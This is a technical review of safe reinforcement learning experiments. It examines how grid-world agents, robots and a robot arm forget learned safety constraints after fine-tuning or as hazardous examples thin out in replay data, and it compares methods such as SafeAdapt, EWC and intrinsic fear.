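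## Re-testing the first task after training on a second

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker trained agents to be safe on one task, fine-tuned them on a second, and then tested safety and reward on the first with learning switched off. The navigation experiments did not include this re-test. In one of the two grid worlds, nine out of ten agents fine-tuned without protection fell into a hazard they had previously avoided. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights, four out of ten did. In the other grid world, no agent entered a hazard in the re-test, but the agents lost about half their reward.

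### Two grid worlds

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice one square at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode with no points. In the second task, the holes are in different places. The agent observes its position and a label for the current task, so a single policy could in principle solve both.

In Poisoned Apple, the agent earns 1 point for each good apple it collects and loses 1 point for each poisoned one. Collecting a poisoned apple does not end the episode. The second task rearranges the apples. The agent receives no task label, but its observation shows which apples are poisoned.

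The researchers labelled an action unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole or onto a poisoned apple, instead of setting a cost limit in either world. They call a state safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action in every safety-critical state is safe.

The agents learned the first task with ordinary PPO, for up to 500,000 steps in Frozen Lake and 20,000 in Poisoned Apple. The researchers then used the labels to train the network directly, raising the probability of permitted actions until the policy was safe in every critical state, and checked that it could still do the task. Every agent was therefore fully safe on the first task before it began the second, unlike the running robots and the arm with the mug.

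Fine-tuning used PPO without the labels and ran for at most 50,000 steps in Frozen Lake and 20,000 in Poisoned Apple. It could stop early once the agent did well enough on the second task, so longer training might have caused more forgetting.

### What the agents lost

These are averages over ten seeds. The columns for critical states and safe episodes refer to the first task.

| World | Agent | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
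|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | No protection | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple | No protection | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
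| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The Frozen Lake averages and standard deviations are consistent with one test episode per agent. Without protection, nine agents fell into a hole and the tenth neither fell nor reached the goal. With EWC, four fell, three reached the goal and three did neither. The rise in expected cost on the first task directly measures constraint forgetting. If a fall has a cost of 1, the expected cost rose from 0 to 0.9 without protection and to 0.4 with EWC.

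Very few unsafe choices were apparently enough to cause the loss of safety. The unprotected agents' critical-state score of 0.88, with no spread between seeds, fits one unsafe choice per agent among eight critical squares, the number in Frozen Lake's standard 4-by-4 map. Nine of these agents walked into a hole. EWC's score of 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.06, fits five agents making one unsafe choice each and five making none. All the agents, with and without EWC, performed perfectly on the second task, so monitoring their progress there would not have revealed the problem.

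In Frozen Lake, an agent that falls never reaches the goal, so the loss of reward can't be smaller than the loss of safety. Unprotected agents lost all of their reward and 90% of their safe episodes, while EWC agents lost 70% of their reward and 40% of their safe episodes. Because the rules of the game determine this ordering, it is little evidence about whether agents forget how to earn reward more easily than how to stay safe.

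This link didn't appear in Poisoned Apple, where unprotected agents lost more than half their reward on the first task but never stepped on a poisoned apple in the re-test. They would still have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of critical states on average, but they didn't pass through those states. A different starting square or a little randomness in their movements might have exposed the problem.

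Poison has the same code in the observation in both tasks, so training on the second may have maintained the agents' avoidance of it. But the original policy had probably not learned a general rule about poison. Before any fine-tuning, it completed the second task in every run with a reward of −0.04, which is consistent with collecting one good apple and one poisoned one. Alternatively, the fine-tuned agents may have collected fewer apples on the first task and so had fewer chances to step on a poisoned one.

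EWC's slightly higher reward on the first task is less encouraging than it looks. The averages fit nine agents that ended up like the unprotected ones and one that kept its old behaviour on both tasks:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.91 + 1.96}{10} \approx 1.02, \qquad \frac{9 \times 0.96 - 0.04}{10} = 0.86.$$

If so, the only agent that EWC helped to remember the first task had failed to learn the second.

The researchers list a single EWC penalty strength, $\lambda = 5{,}000$, for both worlds. In Frozen Lake, a stronger penalty might have prevented more falls, since every EWC agent learned the second task perfectly and there was room to restrict the weights further. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on EWC, but they don't show how well it can perform at its best.

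### A box of safe weights

The SafeAdapt method replaces EWC's penalty with a hard boundary. Before fine-tuning, it computes an interval around each weight, chosen so that the policy stays safe in every critical state of the first task as long as all weights remain inside their intervals. The agent then trains as usual, but after each update the algorithm moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge:

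$$\theta \leftarrow \text{clip}\bigl(\hat{\theta},\; \theta_{\text{source}} - \alpha,\; \theta_{\text{source}} + \alpha\bigr).$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the result of the ordinary update, $\theta_{\text{source}}$ contains the weights at the end of the first task, and $\alpha$ contains the distance each may move. The researchers call the permitted region a Rashomon set.

To find the region, the algorithm passes whole ranges of weights through the network, layer by layer, and obtains guaranteed bounds on its outputs. It then widens the intervals as far as it can while the total probability of permitted actions stays above

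$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

in every critical state, where $M$ is the largest number of permitted actions in any of those states. Suppose three of four actions are permitted. Their total probability must exceed 3/4, so the forbidden action has a probability below 1/4. At least one permitted action must then have a probability above 1/4, which makes it more likely than the forbidden one.

This test is stricter than necessary, because a policy can fail it and still choose a permitted action everywhere. The bounds also become looser in deeper networks. Both effects can shrink the region and rule out harmless changes.

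The guarantee applies only when the agent always takes its most probable action. PPO samples actions at random during training, so an agent that resumed learning on the first task could still fall into a hole. The guarantee also does not cover reward. In Frozen Lake, one of the ten SafeAdapt agents no longer reached the goal of the first task, and in Poisoned Apple, the SafeAdapt agents lost as much reward as the unprotected agents.

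SafeAdapt also had information that EWC did not. It used the labels for every critical state of the first task, while EWC estimated parameter importance from at most 1,000 states recorded in training. An agent that kept practising the labelled safe actions during fine-tuning would be a closer comparison. In worlds this small, such practice would take little compute and might prevent every fall, though it would not provide a proof of safety. The experiments did not include such an agent.

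### Larger grids

The researchers repeated the experiment on Frozen Lake maps of three sizes with a different layout, which they call diagonal:

| Grid | Agent | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | No protection | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
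| 6 × 6 | No protection | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | No protection | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The map's layout affected the safety of unprotected agents more than its size did. They acted safely on 88% of critical squares on the standard 4-by-4 map but only 53% on the diagonal one, and the figure barely changed as the grid grew. Moving in a random direction would be safe 75% of the time next to one hole and 50% next to two. These agents had therefore kept little or none of their avoidance of holes, and all of them fell into one.

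EWC agents made safe choices on a larger share of critical squares as the grid grew, yet fewer of them completed an episode safely. A longer route gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it chose correctly on each critical square with a probability of 0.79, independently of the others, it would get past nine of them with a probability of

$$0.79^9 \approx 0.12,$$

the same as the share of safe episodes on the largest grid. The real errors were probably not independent, but the example shows how an agent can remember most of its safe choices and still almost always fail.

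SafeAdapt kept every agent safe at all three sizes. Its reward on the second task fell only on the 8-by-8 grid, from 1.00 to 0.88, and the researchers suggest that larger worlds may bring a trade-off between keeping safety and learning something new. The evidence for this trade-off is weak. An average of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33 fits seven successes in eight runs, in which case a single failure would account for the whole drop, although the researchers report ten seeds. The restriction on the weights is a plausible cause, since the other methods had no failures on that grid with the same network, but a few more seeds could change the result.

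### A second method from the same researchers

Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli describe a closely related method, CertAlign, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*. It also confines updates to a region of weights with a proven property, but here the property is that the agent retains its behaviour on the first task, which is broader than avoiding hazards. They tested it on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft.

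According to their abstract, CertAlign was the only method that preserved the earlier behaviour both provably and in the tests, while still leaving some ability to learn the second task. The abstract gives no figures for how much the other methods lost. The two papers share all three authors, one environment and most of the technique, so the Frozen Lake result does not independently confirm the earlier one, even if Anisimov and colleagues wrote new code and reran everything.

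Lunar Lander could add to the grid results because the spacecraft's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list every critical state as the researchers did for the grids. But CertAlign, like EWC, would preserve unsafe behaviour as readily as safe behaviour.

### From forbidden squares to cost limits

The grid worlds show that fine-tuning can destroy a safety property an agent had demonstrated, but they are a poor guide to how much a robot's cost would rise. In a grid world, an agent that always takes its most probable action follows one route, which either includes a bad square or doesn't. A running robot's cost builds up over many steps, so if later training made its gait slightly faster, the cost might rise only from 20 to 30.

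Frozen Lake also makes forgetting unusually likely, because its two tasks conflict. Squares that were holes in the first task can be part of the best route in the second, and the agent can tell which rule applies only from the task label. The speed limit and the mug in Coursey and colleagues' experiments created no such conflict. The closest robotic equivalent of Frozen Lake would be a warehouse robot whose no-go areas change from one job to the next.

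Labels that consider only the next step would also be harder to use on a robot. In these worlds, an agent next to a hole can always move in a safe direction, and *SafeAdapt* needs at least one permitted action in every critical state. A vehicle travelling fast towards an obstacle may have no safe action left, because it should have braked several steps earlier. The researchers acknowledge that their method covers only finite sets of states and actions, and they propose extending it to continuous ones and to rules that cover several steps ahead.

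### A robot arm adapted to one target at a time

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a frozen test with a cost limit and a physical robot in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained an industrial arm to reach a target and stay there using two joints. If a joint reached its safety limit, the episode ended with a cost equal to the arm's distance from the target multiplied by the number of steps left.

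The arm first learned to reach four targets in simulation, with noisy observations and randomly varied joint properties. Training used PCRPO, a constrained algorithm that reduces only cost when cost is well above the limit and increases only reward when cost is well below it. Near the limit it does both, and if the two goals conflict, it removes the part of each update that works against the other.

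Josifovski and colleagues then adapted the policy to one target after another, on the real arm and in a realistic simulation of it. For each target, they updated the policy ten times, using ten episodes per update, with the cost limit set to a tenth of the original. They tested all four combinations of training with or without cost in the objective and with or without EWC. Coursey and colleagues' experiments with Safe EWC did not include all four.

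After training on each target, they froze the policy and tested it on that target and the other three. The arm had trained on all four in the original simulation, so poor results on the other three can reveal forgetting. But these tests were on the real arm or in the realistic simulation, not under the original randomised conditions. The right baseline is therefore the original policy on the same system, where it already hit the joint limits for some targets.

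When cost was ignored during adaptation, the arm became very unsafe both with and without EWC. It sped up, overshot the target and ran into its joint limits, and it did not recover. In this experiment, unlike the running ones, EWC started from a policy trained under a cost limit, but violations still rose.

The reward may have encouraged the violations. At each step, the arm loses reward equal to its distance from the target, and the losses stop when the episode ends. An arm that is 0.5 units away with 50 steps left can avoid losing 25 points by running into a joint limit, which ends the episode. The cost is designed to cancel exactly this gain, so without it the arm could get more reward by violating a limit. The arm may therefore have learned that it no longer had a reason to stay within the limits, so the rise in cost doesn't show that it had forgotten how.

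When adaptation included cost, the overall cost was lower than the original policy's, with or without EWC. Without EWC, the policy's combined score for reward and cost was clearly worse on the other three targets than on the one it had just practised. The gap was small with EWC, and only that version beat the original policy's combined score across all four targets. Josifovski and colleagues plot these results but give no values in the text.

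Because cost improved in both versions, the gap without EWC was probably mostly a loss of reward. The training results support this, since on the real arm the version without EWC started each new target with a much lower reward than the others. Both versions had reduced cost by approaching the target more slowly or staying away from it. An arm that moves this way is unlikely to reach a joint limit wherever the target is. The experiment is therefore better evidence that EWC preserved skill than that it preserved constraint satisfaction.

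With EWC, the arm also took longer to become safe on targets where the original policy performed badly. The penalty worked as intended, in that the weights that mattered most in simulation changed least, but some of those weights were producing the unsafe movements. A stronger penalty would have slowed the correction further.

In a second task, the arm had to grasp a small box without hitting the stand beneath it. After adaptation with both EWC and cost, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to 0. With five seeds, this could be a rise from one success to three. Josifovski and colleagues adapted the policy to a single box position and compared it only with the original policy, so the grasping results show that the arm improved but not whether it forgot anything.

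## Hazards forgotten without a change of task

An agent's training data change even when its task does not, because the agent collects the data itself. As it gets better at avoiding a hazard, it has less new experience of that hazard to learn from. In all the experiments so far, violations rose after the task changed. If the shortage of new experience alone can bring violations back, some of the forgetting that seems to be caused by a new task may have happened anyway.

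### How avoidance can undo itself

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016, revised 2018) describes a loop. A policy trained on data that include accidents learns to avoid them, so it then collects data with almost no accidents. Further training on the new data can produce a policy that has accidents again.

The third step depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. A table with a separate entry for every state would keep its old values for dangerous states, because experience in safe states would not overwrite them. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so updates that improve its estimates in safe states also shift its estimates near the hazard. The shift goes uncorrected when the data contain no hazardous examples.

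Many algorithms slow this forgetting with a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (each a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) from which they draw random batches for training. A buffer of fixed size eventually drops its old accidents. Even in a buffer that keeps everything, accidents become a smaller share of the data as safe transitions accumulate. If an agent has 1,000 accidents in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, accidents make up 1% of the buffer after those 100,000 steps but only 0.01% after ten million. About one in every 156 batches of 64 transitions would then include an accident.

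Drifting estimates don't necessarily make an agent less safe, since they could also make the hazard look worse than it is. The risk is greater when reward rises right up to the hazard, as it does for a robot that earns more reward the faster it runs. A network trained only on speeds below the limit may predict even higher reward above it. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber rewarded for a closer shave. An agent that re-enters a hazard collects new data about it, so the loop should produce repeated lapses rather than one permanent loss.

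Some evidence for parts of the loop comes from experiments without hazards. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) describes how a partly trained robot gripper hovers over an object in almost the same pose, filling its buffer with thousands of nearly identical transitions. *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic* (2019) reports an experiment that varied only the buffer size, from 100,000 to a million transitions. On the Ant and a walking robot, agents with the smallest buffer learned fastest over the first 750,000 steps, but their performance then levelled off below that of agents with larger buffers. The paper suggests that the networks forgot how to act in states no longer in the buffer, though the experiment did not test this directly. That would be forgetting on a single task, but of how to earn reward rather than how to satisfy a constraint.

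A gap of this kind can also stay hidden during training. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that explored for longer, and so had more varied data, ended up with the best action in a larger share of the states they could reach, but performed hardly any better during training. The buffer never dropped any data, so the agents with less varied data had probably never learned the best action in those extra states, rather than forgotten it. But an agent that had forgotten a hazard could also perform as well as one that had not, until something returned it to that hazard.

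### A player on a hill

Lipton and colleagues tested deep Q-learning, in which a network (a deep Q-network, or DQN) estimates the future reward of each possible action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They designed a game called Adventure Seeker to be as simple as possible. The player's position on a hill is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves left or right:

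$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad a_t \in \{-1, +1\},$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn equals $s$, so it pays to stay high on the hill, towards the right. Beyond 1 the player falls off and the episode ends.

The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal version of this policy, but with more training it alternated between that version and one that moved right everywhere. A player who always moves right covers about 0.01 per turn and, starting from the middle of the hill, falls after roughly 50 turns. Although the task never changed, the rate of falls per turn over several runs settled at a level that stayed constant with further training.

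The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some researchers suspected that the problem arose because ordinary Q-learning does not learn the value of the policy the agent is following. Lipton and colleagues tried a version of the network that does, but it did not solve the problem. This result is relevant to CPO and the PPO-based algorithms because they also learn from the policy they are following.

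To prevent the lapses, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Half of this network's training examples come from the last states before past catastrophes, even after catastrophes have become rare. The algorithm multiplies the estimated probability by a "fear factor" and subtracts the result from the value the DQN learns to predict.

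On Adventure Seeker, with a range of five steps and a fear factor of 40, every agent with this penalty stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With the penalty and a short range, some agents had only a few hundred, but others failed because the second network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues then used a range of 20 steps. On the Atari game Seaquest, the penalty raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

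These results are consistent with the loop but don't establish it. Lipton and colleagues don't show how the network's estimates near the edge changed before each collapse, or how rare falls had become in the data by then. They acknowledge that Q-learning with neural networks can also oscillate for other reasons. They also found that training more often on remembered failures did no better than the plain DQN, though it should have helped if missing data were the whole problem.

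The success of the fear penalty doesn't answer the question either. According to the published pseudocode, the algorithm also subtracts the fear factor from the value of any move that ends the episode. These agents therefore lost an extra 40 points for falling, in a game that gives at most 1 point per turn. Testing a plain DQN with the same penalty for falling would have separated the improvement due to remembering danger from that due to harsher punishment.

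Adventure Seeker has no separate cost or cost limit, so it can't show whether safety declines faster than reward. As in Frozen Lake, an accident ends the episode, so safety and reward decline together.

### When the memory itself forgets

*Hazard Compression*, a paper listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests the loop in an agent with a cost penalty. It uses a method from *Prioritized Generative Replay*, which Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024) developed to make learning more efficient. Useful transitions tend to be rare, and training repeatedly on the same few can cause overfitting. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a generative model on the agent's experience to serve as a second memory alongside the buffer. The model produces synthetic transitions of the more useful kinds.

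*Hazard Compression* added a Lagrangian penalty, the adjustable kind that PPO-Lag uses. As the penalty suppressed violations, hazardous transitions disappeared from the buffer. The experiment periodically retrained its generative model on that buffer. This was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, and its "hazard fidelity" fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. An agent that learns from such a model has few hazardous examples in either its real or its synthetic data.

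The remedy was a separate store of rare events, which kept hazardous transitions available whenever the model was retrained. Hazard fidelity recovered to 8.6%, about two thirds of its original level, and violations fell by 99.8% on a running task with a speed limit.

This supports the loop more directly than Lipton and colleagues' results do, because the experiment changed the supply of hazardous data without introducing a new task, and violations changed with it. The strength of that support depends on details missing from the abstract, which is the only part of the paper on the conference site. ICML lists *Hazard Compression* twice, under different subtitles, but the two abstracts report identical results, so they count as one experiment.

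The abstract describes hazard fidelity only as the output of a diagnostic probe. If it is the share of synthetic transitions that are hazardous, it should decline somewhat even in a faithful model, because a safer agent has fewer hazards in its buffer to imitate. The drop would be better evidence of forgetting if the probe tested the model on specific hazardous situations and found that it could no longer reproduce them.

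The baseline for the 99.8% reduction is also unclear. If it is an agent with the same penalty but no store of rare events, the reduction is due to the store. If it is an agent trained without any penalty, much of the reduction could come from the penalty itself. The abstract does not report the reward on the speed-limited task either, and a robot that barely moves would also have very few violations.

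On a second task, the agent failed for a different reason. Hazard fidelity stayed high, so the generative model had not lost its hazardous examples. Instead, the penalty weight had grown out of control because the sum of past excesses kept growing, a problem called integral windup. The same problem may have kept CPPO-PID from learning the mug tasks.

Two changes to training fixed most of this. The penalty weight rose gradually at the start, and gradient clipping capped the size of each update. The agent then earned 99.6% as much reward as one without a constraint, while its cost fell by 76%. The abstract gives neither the final cost nor the limit, so the agent may still have violated the constraint. For example, an agent that began at a cost of 200 would end at 48, well above a limit of 25.

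The two tasks would be hard to tell apart from reward and cost alone. Logging the penalty weight takes almost no extra work. In task-change experiments, it would help show whether cost rose after a switch because of forgetting or because the penalty weight was left over from the old task.

### What a task-change experiment should compare

If agents can lapse on a single task, a comparison of cost before and after a new task does not show that the new task caused the rise. The experiment also needs a control agent that keeps training on the first task for just as long. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the policy after training on task A and then task B, and let $\pi_{AA}$ be the policy after the same total number of steps on task A alone. With cost measured on task A, the part of the rise due to the change of task is

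$$J_C^{(A)}(\pi_{AB}) - J_C^{(A)}(\pi_{AA}).$$

Suppose an agent's cost on task A is 20 when it finishes training on it and 60 after training on task B, so the constraint forgetting is 40. The new task accounts for all 40 points if the control agent's cost is still 20, but for only 15 of them if the control agent's cost has risen to 45 over the same period.

Researchers have to test the control more than once, because an agent like the one on the hill could be in a safe phase at one test and an unsafe phase at the next. A researcher who switched tasks just before a collapse could easily blame the switch for the sudden loss of safety.

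Coursey and colleagues trained every algorithm on the same sequence of tasks, and their main results include no agent that stayed on the first task throughout. For the running robots, the missing control would be an intact robot trained for all eight million steps. Its costs could be compared with those of the damaged robots after two, five and seven million steps, when the damaged robots got their intact bodies back. The same kind of control would help to interpret the robot arm's onset spikes, which Coursey and colleagues take as a sign of forgetting.

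For some results, it matters less that no control agents kept training on the first task. In *SafeAdapt*, nine out of ten unprotected agents walked into a hole on the first Frozen Lake map after fine-tuning on the second. Drift on a single task is unlikely to explain so many failures, because an agent still training on the first map would have lost its reward with every fall, and it would have had to start falling within 50,000 steps. Training ten more agents on the first map alone would be an easy way to check.

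Agents with a cost limit above zero may also be less prone to the loop, because they have no reason to avoid the hazard completely and so keep collecting examples of it. On the Ant, the constrained algorithms commit an estimated 12 to 21 violations per episode, or 240 to 420 per epoch of 20,000 steps, far more than the occasional accident in the diluted-buffer example.

A new task can cut off the supply of hazardous data. The HalfCheetah without its front leg was probably too slow to break the speed limit often, so CPO trained for a million steps with almost no examples of running too fast before the leg was restored. An intact control agent would have kept running near the limit. If its cost stayed steady while the repaired robot's cost jumped, the new task would be responsible, but the cause could still be a shortage of hazardous data, as in *Hazard Compression*. Mixing stored violations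 from the intact body into training on the damaged one would test that explanation.
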